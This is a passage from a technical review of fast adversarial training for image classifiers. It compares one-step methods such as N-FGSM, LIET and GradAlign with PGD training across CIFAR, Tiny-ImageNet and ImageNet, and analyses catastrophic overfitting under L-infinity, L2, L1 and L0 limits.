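| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 2,605 | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 2,344 | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 11,463 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 2,647 | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 2,657 | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 11,200 |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64 ± 0.38% | 1,824 | 26.20 ± 0.26% | 1,878 | 18.74 ± 0.11% | 10,000 |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 5,612 | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 5,613 | 17.87 ± 0.19% | 35,944 |
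| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 1,941 | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 2,063 | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 8,163 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 1,902 | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 2,066 | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 8,129 |
| ELLE | 32.46 ± 25.27% | 2,943 | 21.21 ± 2.37% | 2,935 | 18.81 ± 0.21% | 19,270 |

LIET and FGSM-PGI stay within about 0.6 points of PGD with averaging on all three datasets. FGSM-RS-CS is the fastest method that comes close on the two CIFAR datasets, where it takes about a quarter of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, GradAlign takes longer than PGD training and produces a less robust model.

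NuAT is the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10 but the least robust of all the methods in the other two tables. This is a large exception to Pan and Yao's statement that the ranking of methods is broadly the same across datasets. GAT and FGSM-PCO also do well on CIFAR-10, at about 49%, but fall to about 11% on Tiny-ImageNet. A good CIFAR-10 score is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on other datasets.

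### Which PGD training is the baseline

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training with much less computation. Their results support the claim of matching PGD better than the claim of surpassing it. On CIFAR-10, 14 of the 18 one-step methods in the benchmark beat PGD without weight averaging, but none beats PGD with averaging on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, only LIET beats PGD with averaging, by 0.11 points, which is less than the standard deviation across PGD's seeds.

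The one-step methods all use weight averaging, so PGD with averaging is the fair baseline. PGD without averaging also scores only 44.33% here, lower than the 48.3% that You and Lee measured for PGD-10 training on CIFAR-10 and the 47.0% that Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured. Jia and colleagues, apparently using no averaging for either method, measured 49.0% for FGSM-PGI and 48.9% for PGD training. One-step and multi-step training therefore perform about equally well at this radius when both use averaging or neither does.

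Even PGD with averaging is a plain form of multi-step training. NuAT, LIET and FGSM-PGI all penalise changes in the network's outputs, and the PGD baselines do not. Such additions can help multi-step training too. You and Lee found that their bound raised PGD-10's accuracy by about as much as N-FGSM's. The benchmark therefore compares elaborate one-step methods with a simple multi-step one. This comparison is useful for choosing among existing methods, but it does not show that one attack step is as good as several when everything else is equal. Pan's later reset method also relies on output penalties, and it beat PGD with averaging by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet.

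The choice of test attack matters as much as the baseline. On CIFAR-10, seven one-step methods beat PGD with averaging under PGD-50, a result that on its own would suggest one-step training had overtaken multi-step training. LIET leads PGD with averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowers robust accuracy by 3.7 points for PGD with averaging, 6.0 for LIET, and 13.1 for Kim and colleagues' method, which chooses a perturbation length for each image.

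The comparison should also include clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, LIET nearly matches PGD's robustness but classifies only 50.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 57.6% for PGD with averaging. FGSM-PGI's robust accuracy is 0.35 points lower than LIET's, but its clean accuracy is 56.6%, and most users would probably prefer that tradeoff.

Training against larger perturbations can raise robust accuracy while lowering clean accuracy, so a one-step method can appear to close the gap with multi-step training simply by using them. When De Jorge and colleagues increased the N-FGSM training perturbation from 8/255 to 12/255 and tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, accuracy under PGD-50-10 rose from 48.1% to 50.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 80.6% to 71.5%.

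### Seeds and hidden collapses

ELLE's standard deviation of 25 points makes its mean of 32% nearly meaningless. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the three runs. If two of them had similar scores, those two reached about 47% under AutoAttack and the third about 3%. The same calculation for the other attacks gives a consistent picture of the third run:

| ELLE on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, reconstructed | Two similar runs | Third run |
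|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 88% |
| PGD-10 | 53% | 47% |
| PGD-50 | 52% | 37% |
| CR Attack | 47% | 25% |
| AutoAttack | 47% | 3% |

The third run must have collapsed in a way that PGD-10 barely detects. The benchmark uses PGD-10 to choose checkpoints, so it was unlikely to reject this one. Pan describes another such case, a collapsed network that scored 43.2% on validation images under PGD-10 and 7.5% under AutoAttack. The collapse showed in the direction of the training attack, which had a cosine of only 0.055 with the direction of a PGD attack. Multiplying the validation score by this cosine would have ruled the checkpoint out.

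Choosing the best checkpoint often works as early stopping and hides the collapse. Plain FGSM training scores 37.28 ± 0.30% on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark, but all three of Pan's runs with the same settings collapsed around epoch 20. The benchmark's score comes from averaged weights that were still robust, so the method looks weak but dependable, and the table doesn't show that the rest of the run was useless. At least 11 of the benchmark's 63 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed at some point.

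FGSM-RS probably had the same problem in one of its three runs. Its mean and standard deviation are consistent with two networks at about 46% and one at about 37%, the level of plain FGSM. If one run in three fails like this, getting a good network takes 1.5 attempts on average, or about 2,850 seconds on CIFAR-10. A single LIET run takes less time and produces a more robust network. Three seeds are too few to estimate the failure rate, but they do show that the time for one run understates how long an unreliable method takes to produce a good network.

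The benchmark's Tiny-ImageNet table also leaves out one method, the combination of N-FGSM and AAER. Pan later reported the combination's accuracy under AutoAttack as 8.74 ± 11.65%, so at least one run must have lost nearly all its robustness.

Networks that do not collapse are very similar despite the many methods used to train them. Pan ranked 500 images by how well they survived AutoAttack and compared the rankings between networks. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.82 across 16 networks that had not collapsed. For a collapsed network it was 0.39. Ranking the images by difficulty without an attack gave 0.79, so most of the agreement reflects how hard the images are in general.

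### Radius, dataset and network size

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that one-step and multi-step training performed almost equally well up to a radius of 6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on SVHN. They tested robustness on 1,000 images, so a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 1.6 points, and small differences would have been hard to see.

In De Jorge and colleagues' results, the gap between PGD-10 and N-FGSM training opens earlier and widens gradually. The table gives PGD-10's lead in percentage points. All the networks were trained for 15 or 30 epochs and tested against PGD-50-10 at the radius used in training.

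| Dataset and network | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | −0.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.5 | – |

The two methods are practically equal only at a radius of 2/255. One-step training can be less robust than multi-step training even at a radius where it is stable. At 6/255 on CIFAR-10, even plain FGSM training does not collapse with a ResNet-18, but it is 2.5 points less robust than PGD-10 training. De Jorge and colleagues think the gap grows with the radius because a larger region gives a multi-step attack more to explore.

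The dataset matters at least as much as the radius. PGD-10 leads by more on SVHN at 6/255 than on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. AAER also did poorly on PathMNIST, the tissue-image dataset on which N-FGSM nearly failed at 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues measured only 1.9% accuracy for AAER under AutoAttack. They attribute the difficulty to finer textures, classes that lie closer together and uneven class sizes.

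A larger network mainly makes the simplest methods fail at smaller perturbation sizes. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS reached 46.1% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18 but 0% with a wide residual network trained on the same schedule. Plain FGSM was already unreliable on the wide network at 6/255, where its robust accuracy averaged 38.7% with a standard deviation of 26.5 points. N-FGSM's deficit relative to multi-step training hardly changed with network size until 16/255. The table omits the wide network's PGD-10 results on SVHN because they are almost identical to the ResNet-18's, probably due to a copying error.

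Training length has a similar effect on FGSM-RS. N-FGSM avoids catastrophic overfitting on a long schedule, but its best checkpoint is less than half a percentage point more robust under PGD-50-10 than the network from a 30-epoch run. GradAlign overfit catastrophically on the long schedule with its usual penalty weight of 0.2. With a weight of 0.63 it stayed robust, but its best checkpoint was no better than the network from the short run.

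Output penalties can extend near-parity to somewhat larger radii. De Jorge and colleagues added the penalties from GAT and NuAT to N-FGSM and tested the networks on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50-10:

| Training method | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 51.0% | 43.3% | 14.9% | 1.3% |
| N-FGSM with GAT's penalty | 51.8% | 45.0% | 38.7% | 27.9% |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 34.4% | 17.5% | 3.3% |
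| N-FGSM with NuAT's penalty | 51.1% | 44.6% | 38.2% | 29.2% |
| PGD-10 | 51.3% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% |

On their own, GAT and NuAT fail above 8/255 or 10/255. With N-FGSM's stronger noise, they perform about as well as PGD-10 training up to 10/255, but worse at larger perturbations. These scores may overstate the combinations' robustness, because PGD evaluation tends to overestimate the robustness of models trained with output penalties. NuAT's penalty also lowers clean accuracy, from 80.6% to 74.6% at 8/255.

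### Two attack steps instead of one

When PGD-10 training takes too much compute, PGD-2 is often a better alternative than another one-step method. In de Jorge and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-2 used one more forward-backward pass per update than N-FGSM, and its robust accuracy was 1.5 points higher. PGD-10 used eight more passes than PGD-2 and gained another 1.8 points.

The result depends on a detail that is easy to get wrong. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared three versions of PGD-2 training at 8/255:

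| PGD-2 version | Robust accuracy, PGD-50-10 |
|---|---|
| Random start, steps of ε/2 | 45.1% |
| Random start, steps of ε | 48.1% |
| Start at the clean image, steps of ε/2 | 48.4% |

The first version is no better than FGSM-RS, so outperforming that version is weak evidence for a one-step method. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also cite an earlier comparison in which a three-step baseline reached only 32.5% accuracy under a weaker attack. They suspect that the baseline's step size caused the low result.

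PGD-2 can collapse too. In de Jorge and colleagues' runs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was stable up to 12/255, but at 14/255 its results varied widely between seeds. On SVHN at 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 47.3% robust accuracy with little variation, while de Jorge and colleagues measured 20.7% with a standard deviation of 18.6 points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradual increase of the radius over the first five epochs may have kept their training stable. At 12/255, their PGD-2 training also became unreliable, and adding GradAlign raised its robust accuracy from 14.3% to 31.3%. That is better than N-FGSM or GradAlign with a single step, but seven points below PGD-10.

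Unfortunately, Pan and Yao's benchmark does not include PGD-2, even though several of the one-step methods it tests take about as long. Based on the number of passes, PGD-2 should take 1.5 times as long as FGSM-RS. On CIFAR-10, LIET took 1.4 times as long, NuAT 1.5 times and GradAlign 3 times, although all three use one attack step. The extra time comes from additional forward passes, penalties and, for GradAlign, double backpropagation. PGD-2 with weight averaging would be the natural comparison for NuAT and LIET. If its deficit to PGD-10 stayed at 1.8 points, it would score about 49% under AutoAttack, a little below both, but this is a guess that has not been tested.

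Small differences in the benchmark's training times are unreliable. N-FGSM with AAER computes a penalty on top of everything N-FGSM does, yet it took 16% less time on CIFAR-100. FGSM-RS-CS was also faster than FGSM-RS on both CIFAR datasets. The savings over PGD training are far larger than this noise, since N-FGSM took 28% of PGD training's time on CIFAR-10 and 29% on Tiny-ImageNet.

### ImageNet and larger networks

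On ImageNet, one-step training is stable at the usual small radii but does not clearly match multi-step training. At 4/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM network reached 30.6% accuracy under PGD-50-10, about six points below Shafahi and colleagues' PGD-2 network, which had trained for far longer. Adding noise brings little benefit when catastrophic overfitting does not occur. In de Jorge and colleagues' runs at 2/255, N-FGSM and plain FGSM differed by at most 0.2 points.

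Researchers seem to rarely use many attack steps when training on ImageNet. *Adversarial Training* (2024), a survey, lists 13 robust ImageNet networks, none of which was trained with more than three steps. The table shows some of them. ViT, XCiT and Swin are transformers, and the others are convolutional networks. Robust accuracy on ImageNet normally means accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Network | Attack steps | Parameters (millions) | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
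|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 1 | 22 | 100 | 66.6% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 1 | 25 | 100 | 67.4% | 35.5% |
| XCiT-S12 | 1 | 26 | 110 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1 | 29 | 110 | 71.6% | 44.4% |
| Wide-ResNet-50-2 | 3 | 69 | 100 | 68.8% | 38.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 2 | 87 | 300 | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2 | 89 | 50 | 76.0% | 55.8% |
| Swin-B | 3 | 88 | 300 | 76.2% | 56.2% |
| Swin-L | 3 | 197 | – | 78.9% | 59.6% |

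These networks differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the number of steps, but architecture clearly matters a lot. ConvNeXt-T, trained with one attack step, is 6.3 points more robust than Wide-ResNet-50-2, which was trained with three steps and has more than twice as many parameters. Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B both have just under 90 million parameters, and Swin-B is only 0.4 points more robust, although it trained for six times as many epochs.

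Every network in the survey's list that used one-step training has fewer than 30 million parameters. The larger networks used two or three steps, perhaps because their developers expected one-step training to collapse or because they had enough computing power for the extra steps. Training ConvNeXt-B with one, two and three steps on the same schedule, preferably with several seeds, would directly test whether one-step training collapses in a larger network.

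## Collapse under other norms, attacks and architectures

Extra attack steps make catastrophic overfitting less likely but do not rule it out. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five ResNet-18s with PGD-2 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255. Robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points, so some runs stayed fairly robust while others lost nearly all robustness. Free training had 0.00% robust accuracy in every run.

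The length of each step may matter more than the number of steps. At a radius of 16/255, PGD-2 took steps of 8/255, the same length as the FGSM steps that cause collapse at a radius of 8/255. PGD-10, which remained stable, took steps of 3.2/255. De Jorge and colleagues found PGD-2 stable up to a radius of 12/255. If their steps were also half the radius, the longest stable step was 6/255, which is also the limit for plain FGSM training. Free training takes steps as long as the full radius, and only the leftover perturbation protects it from collapse.

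The training schedule matters too. Qin and colleagues saw PGD-2 training collapse in 2019. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, whose PGD-2 runs at 8/255 stayed robust, suggest that their short cyclic schedule acted as a hidden form of early stopping.

Some runs fail by ending in a constant classifier, a network that gives every image the same label, rather than by catastrophic overfitting. On SVHN at 12/255, all five free-training runs failed this way. At 8/255, free training averaged 43.2% robust accuracy with a standard deviation of 12.3 points. The published clean and robust accuracies are both consistent with four healthy runs at about 49% robust accuracy and one constant classifier, so the average may not reflect partial collapse.

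### A one-step attack that chooses its own length

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli replaced FGSM with a single round of DeepFool. Unlike FGSM, DeepFool changes the values only as much as its linear approximation requires. Let D be the lead of the correct class's score over a rival's, and let w be the gradient of that lead with respect to the image. If the network were linear, the smallest L-infinity perturbation that closes the gap would change every value by

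D / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The attack takes this step towards the nearest rival class and adds 2% to get past the boundary.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PGD-10 accuracy began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65. The collapse was much slower than with FGSM and probably too gradual to meet Pan's definition. Training did not collapse at 6/255. Adding a random start prevented collapse even at 16/255, though robust accuracy was lower than it could have been.

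After the collapse, longer DeepFool steps still did more damage than shorter ones, but the attack produced much shorter steps than before. Input gradients grew during the collapse, and the formula suggests that this shortened the steps. With a lead of 2 and gradient entries whose absolute values sum to 100, the step is 0.02, or about 5/255. If the gradients grow tenfold and the lead stays the same, the step shrinks to about 0.5/255. The network also became less linear, as it did with FGSM, so the boundary could be further away than the attack's estimate.

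### Other limits on the perturbation

The discussion so far has mostly concerned the L-infinity limit. The other common limits allow different perturbations, so their one-step attacks differ too. For the earlier three-value image with gradient (0.3, −0.1, 0.02), the table shows the best step under each limit, according to the linear approximation.

| Limit | What it restricts | Best single step |
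|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | The largest change to any value | (ε, −ε, ε) |
| L2 | The length of δ, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²) | (0.95ε, −0.32ε, 0.06ε) |
| L1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring sign | (ε, 0, 0) |
| L0 | The number of pixels changed | With a limit of one pixel, usually a large change to the first value only |

### Why collapse is rarer under L2

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) compared single-step adversarial training under two norms, using a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. Training collapsed with an L-infinity radius of 8/255 but remained stable with an L2 radius of 32/255.

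This comparison is uneven because an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, nearly 14 times the L2 radius in the other run. The effect of curvature grows with the square of the length, so the shorter attack should be much safer whatever the norm. The conference version, *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, restricts the observation to small perturbations.

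*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) provides a somewhat better test. Its one-step L2 training did not collapse at a radius of 0.5, a common choice on CIFAR-10, but that radius is still less than a third of the L2 length of an FGSM perturbation.

Step length is probably only part of the explanation, because an L2 step also depends less on unreliable gradient entries. When a tiny gradient entry changes sign, the matching entry of the FGSM step changes by 2ε, while the L2 step hardly changes. In the two-pixel example, FGSM's step (1, 1) lowers the loss once the curvature h exceeds 0.3. An L2 step of the same length is about (1.26, 0.63) and changes the loss by 0.316 − 0.8h, so it lowers the loss only when h exceeds 0.395.

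L2 training is not immune, however, since Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues caused collapse under L2 by adding class patterns to the images.

### Choosing the norm from the gradient

L2 and L-infinity are two members of a family. The Lp limit restricts

(|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

which is the length when p = 2 and approaches the largest entry as p grows. Mehouachi and Jabari first tried fixed values of p with ε = 8/255. Training was stable at p = 2 and p = 4, but the networks reached only 20–40% accuracy under PGD-50. Robustness improved with p until training collapsed, at p of roughly 16 to 32 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on CIFAR-100.

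They attribute collapse to gradients that become concentrated in a few values while the attack still changes every value by the full amount. Their adaptive method therefore chooses p separately for each image:

1. Compute the gradient g and its participation ratio, N = (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|)² / (g₁² + … + gₙ²). This is the effective number of values that contribute to the gradient, from 1 to n.
2. Find the angle θ between the L2 step and the FGSM step, using cos θ = √(N/n).
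3. Choose q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ) / cos θ − 1) / ΔH. This aims to reduce the angle by a share β, usually between 1% and 10%.
4. Change each value by δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), where ‖g‖_q = (|g₁|^q + … + |gₙ|^q)^(1/q).

The corresponding norm is p = q/(q − 1). As q approaches 1, the step becomes FGSM, and at q = 2 it is the L2 step. The entropy gap ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is spread. If ρᵢ is the share of value i in the sum of the absolute gradients, then

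ΔH = (ρ₁ ln ρ₁ + … + ρₙ ln ρₙ) − (ln ρ₁ + … + ln ρₙ)/n

With β = 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the rule gives the following results for the three-value gradient and a more concentrated version of it.

| Gradient | N | θ | ΔH | p | Step, in units of 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.1, 0.02) | 1.76 | 40° | 0.88 | 17 | (7.9, −7.3, 6.6) |
| (0.3, −0.01, 0.002) | 1.08 | 53° | 2.66 | 23 | (8.0, −6.9, 6.4) |

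The rule is meant to lower p when the gradient becomes concentrated, but here it raises p because the tiny entries widen the entropy gap. It works as intended if the entropy gap falls along with N. Mehouachi and Jabari saw both fall sharply at the onset of collapse in their wide network.

Perturbation length could also explain the evidence that concentration causes the collapse, because lowering p at a fixed ε makes the perturbation shorter. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, an Lp perturbation at 8/255 is at most as long as an FGSM step of 4.8/255 when p = 16, or 6.2/255 when p = 32. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli found that plain FGSM training at a radius of 8/255 stopped collapsing once they cut the step to 5/255 or less. Length alone would therefore roughly predict the values of p at which training fails. Training with plain FGSM steps, shortened to match the adaptive method's perturbation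 length on each image, would separate the two explanations.

Mehouachi and Jabari also prove that adding random noise to a gradient tends to spread it more evenly across its entries, if the noise exceeds enough of the gradient's small entries. Weaker noise slightly concentrates it. This may explain why N-FGSM needs strong noise, but N-FGSM adds noise to the image rather than to the gradient, and that may affect the gradient quite differently.

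### What the adaptive norm achieves

The adaptive method takes little compute, and its results are good, though weaker under stronger attacks. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it scored 37.2% to N-FGSM's 25.1% under PGD-50-10, but only 25.9% to 22.5% under AutoAttack. The two tests evidently used different training runs, because FGSM-RS at 8/255 scored 0.00% under PGD-50-10 but 35.8% under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack.

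Mehouachi and Jabari also tested the method with the code and settings of Pan and Yao's benchmark, at 8/255.

| Training method | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | Time relative to FGSM, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 1.00 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 0.97 |
| Adaptive norm | 46.8% | 24.3% | 1.02 |
| Adaptive norm, noisy start, output penalty | 49.6% | 26.4% | 1.42 |
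| FGSM, noisy start, output penalty | 46.0% | – | 1.40 |

On its own, the adaptive norm did slightly worse than N-FGSM. It also collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 with β = 0.04, the value chosen on CIFAR-10, although the saved checkpoint came from before the collapse. The method therefore still needs tuning for each dataset.

The last two rows differ only in the attack step, so they give a cleaner comparison. With the FGSM step, one of three seeds collapsed at epoch 37, and the other two averaged 49.3% under AutoAttack. With the adaptive step, no seed collapsed. These runs had almost the same robustness as the two FGSM runs that didn't collapse, so the adaptive step seems to help mainly by making training more reliable, though clean accuracy was also about three points higher.

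### L1: ten steps that change too few values

Under an L1 limit, the step that most increases the linear approximation of the loss changes only one input value. Attacks for this limit often instead spread each step over the small share of input values with the largest gradients.

Croce and Hein's *Mind the box* (2021) reports catastrophic overfitting in a network trained with SLIDE, an L1 attack, even though the attack took ten steps. Each step changed 1% of the values in an image, or about 31 values for CIFAR-10. The trained network resisted SLIDE at test time but failed completely against APGD, a stronger L1 attack. A network trained with ten steps of APGD instead stayed robust even against 100 steps.

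Letting SLIDE change 5% of the values at each step also prevented collapse. But the resulting network reached only about 50% robust accuracy, compared with 59.7% for APGD training, so an attack that prevents collapse can still be too weak to train a good network.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues studied one-step L1 training in 2023 and, according to Zhong and colleagues, traced its collapse to overfitting on sparse perturbations, which change only a few values. To prevent this, they proposed Fast-EG-L1, which constructs the perturbation geometrically instead of picking the largest gradient entries. Fast-EG-L1 did not collapse in a run by Zhong and colleagues.

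### L0: the wrong pixels

An L0 attacker can change only a few pixels, but can change each one by any amount. The gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the effect of such changes. An L0 attack can move a value across its whole range, about 32 times as far as an L-infinity attack at 8/255 can, and a pixel with a small gradient may have a large effect when its value changes that much.

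Zhong and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with Sparse-PGD, an attack that chooses which pixels to change and their new colours. They tested the networks with Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of strong L0 attacks that could change up to 20 pixels per image. Robust accuracy was 36.2% after training with 20 attack steps but 0.0% after training with one, and a random start did not help.

They shrank each one-step perturbation towards the clean image to test whether the perturbations were simply too large, as decision boundary distortion would suggest.

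| Share of the perturbation applied | 0% | 20% | 40% | 100% | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after one-step training | 77.5% | 69.1% | 80.4% | 90.4% | 0.0% |

No share of the perturbation came close to defeating the network, although other 20-pixel perturbations defeated it on every image. The attack was changing the wrong pixels, so adjusting how much it changed them could not fix it. GradAlign and adaptive step sizes, which work under L-infinity, were therefore ineffective or insufficient. Letting the training attack change more pixels improved its choice of pixels somewhat, but clean accuracy fell to 32.5% when the limit was 120 pixels.

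This collapse also looked different during training. Clean accuracy fluctuated throughout, and the network did not suddenly become perfectly robust to the one-step attack.

### A rough loss surface and its repair

Zhong and colleagues think the instability comes from how abruptly the worst perturbation can change when the weights do. They prove that, under smoothness assumptions on the network, a weight change from θ₁ to θ₂ alters the weight gradient of the adversarial loss by at most

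A · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + B · ‖δ₁ − δ₂‖ + C

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the worst perturbations before and after the change, and A, B and C are constants. If a tiny update makes a different set of pixels the worst choice, the second term can be large. In L2 length, two perturbations can be at most 1.0 apart under an L2 radius of 0.5, and 3.5 apart under an L-infinity radius of 8/255. If the attacker may change 120 pixels, they can be 26.8 apart.

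They also measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights, because an upper bound does not show that the loss is this rough in real training. The curvature was higher under L0 than under the other three norms, even when the L0 attack could change only one pixel.

Even with 20 steps, training with Sparse-PGD collapsed unless the attack stopped as soon as it fooled the network. Stopping early makes the attack weaker by the usual measure, but without it the weight gradients became much larger.

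Their remedy smooths the training loss in two ways. Soft labels replace the correct class with a running average of the network's past predictions. A trade-off loss combines the losses on clean and attacked images. TRADES does something similar to both, since it adds a penalty to the clean loss for differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked images. The table shows robust accuracy under Sparse-AutoAttack after one-step training.

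| Training loss | Alone | With soft labels | With soft labels and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked images only | 0.0% | 29.3% | 43.8% |
| Trade-off loss | 2.6% | 30.3% | 39.2% |
| TRADES | 31.0% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| TRADES, with an attack that maximises its penalty | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

The best version came within 2.5 points of 20-step TRADES with the same additions (65.5%) and trained in 50 minutes instead of more than five hours. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the attack could change 200 pixels, the gap was about five points.

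The results only partly support the smoothness explanation. The theory predicts that the trade-off loss makes the weight gradients less erratic, but this loss barely improved robustness on its own. Most of the improvement came from soft labels. Their benefit may be specific to L0 or to labels based on past predictions, because plain FGSM training collapsed in Pan's L-infinity runs despite strong label smoothing. TRADES also penalises changes in the network's outputs, which prevents many L-infinity collapses too, so its success does not show that a smoother loss is the reason.

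### Network design and image size

Collapse has been observed in the four-filter network, in wide residual networks and on ImageNet, so it is not limited to one convolutional design or to small images. On ImageNet at 6/255, Mehouachi and Jabari's adaptive method reached 19.8% accuracy under PGD-50-10 with a ResNet-50. That is 2.7 points more than de Jorge and colleagues had reported for N-FGSM, but the difference may be partly due to the training set-up.

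The robust ImageNet networks in the 2024 survey provide limited evidence about vision transformers. ViT-S and XCiT-S12 were robust after training with one attack step, so one-step training does not always collapse in a transformer. But Andriushchenko and Flammarion's plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at 4/255 either. Researchers would have to compare transformers with convolutional networks of similar size at larger radii, where the latter fail, to find out whether either is more prone to collapse.

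### What the cases have in common

In each of these collapses, the training attack stopped finding harmful perturbations that still existed within the allowed region. FGSM followed a gradient that was no longer accurate over the full step, DeepFool stopped too soon, SLIDE changed too few values at a time, and one-step Sparse-PGD perturbed the wrong pixels. Because the attack missed these harmful perturbations, the training loss did little to penalize vulnerability to them.

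Collapse does not require a single-step attack, the sign function, or a sudden drop within one epoch, although these are familiar features of the L-infinity case. It also does not require that a shorter step in the same direction fool the network. Loss of linearity around the image accompanied collapse with both FGSM and DeepFool. The L0 measurements concern how the loss changes with the weights, so they do not establish that linearity around the image is also lost in L0 collapse.

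The differences matter most for choosing a remedy. Shorter steps and gradient alignment can help when the attack goes too far in an initially good direction, but an attack that changes the wrong pixels needs a better way to select pixels.

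## What training against a weak attack can and cannot show

In 2020, Wong and colleagues generalised from FGSM-RS, concluding that defenders need strong attacks to test a network but not to train it. They thought a rough solution to the inner maximisation was enough for training, but left open when it would fail.

The opposing view is that training lowers the loss only at the perturbations the attack finds. A network can lower that loss either by becoming robust or by making the attack fail, as Tramèr and colleagues warned in 2017, and the loss does not favour robustness. Both views have good evidence. A solver proved that a network trained with FGSM-RS was robust on most MNIST images at a small radius, but networks trained with the same method on CIFAR-10 lose all robustness when training runs for longer.

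### Two ways to lower the training loss

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, put the distinction into a formula. Let L be the average worst-case loss and L̂ the average loss that a particular attack reaches. They call the difference the network's obscurity to that attack:

L̂ = L − obscurity

Obscurity is the worst-case loss minus L̂, the loss under the attack used. It is never negative, because no attack can produce a loss above the worst case. The formula was written for tests, but it also applies to adversarial training, which minimises L̂. A weight update can lower L̂ by reducing the worst-case loss or by increasing obscurity.

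The training loss may not distinguish between the two. In the two-pixel example with h = 0.5, FGSM changes the loss by −0.2, and the worst corner changes it by 0.6. Two different updates both lower the FGSM figure to −0.3:

| Update | Change in loss under FGSM | Worst-case change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reduce the first slope from 0.2 to 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 |
| Raise the curvature h from 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

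### What Danskin's theorem guarantees

If the loss is smooth and exactly one perturbation is the worst, then by Danskin's theorem the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights equals the gradient of the loss at that perturbation. Training can therefore treat the perturbation as fixed when computing this gradient.

Mądry and colleagues stated a stronger corollary, that any worst perturbation gives a descent direction. Their proof shows only that a step along the gradient raises the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step against the gradient also raises it.

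When several perturbations tie for the worst, a gradient step against one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations tie in a network with two weights, and the weight gradients of their losses are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A step of −η(1, 2) lowers the first loss by 5η but raises the second by 3η, so the worst-case loss rises however small η is. A step of −η(1, 0) would have lowered both losses.

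Exact ties are probably rare, but near ties may be common, because when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, they found many perturbations that were far apart but had almost the same loss. Even so, Latorre and colleagues concede that PGD training works better than their corrected method on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common design, and that current theory cannot explain why.

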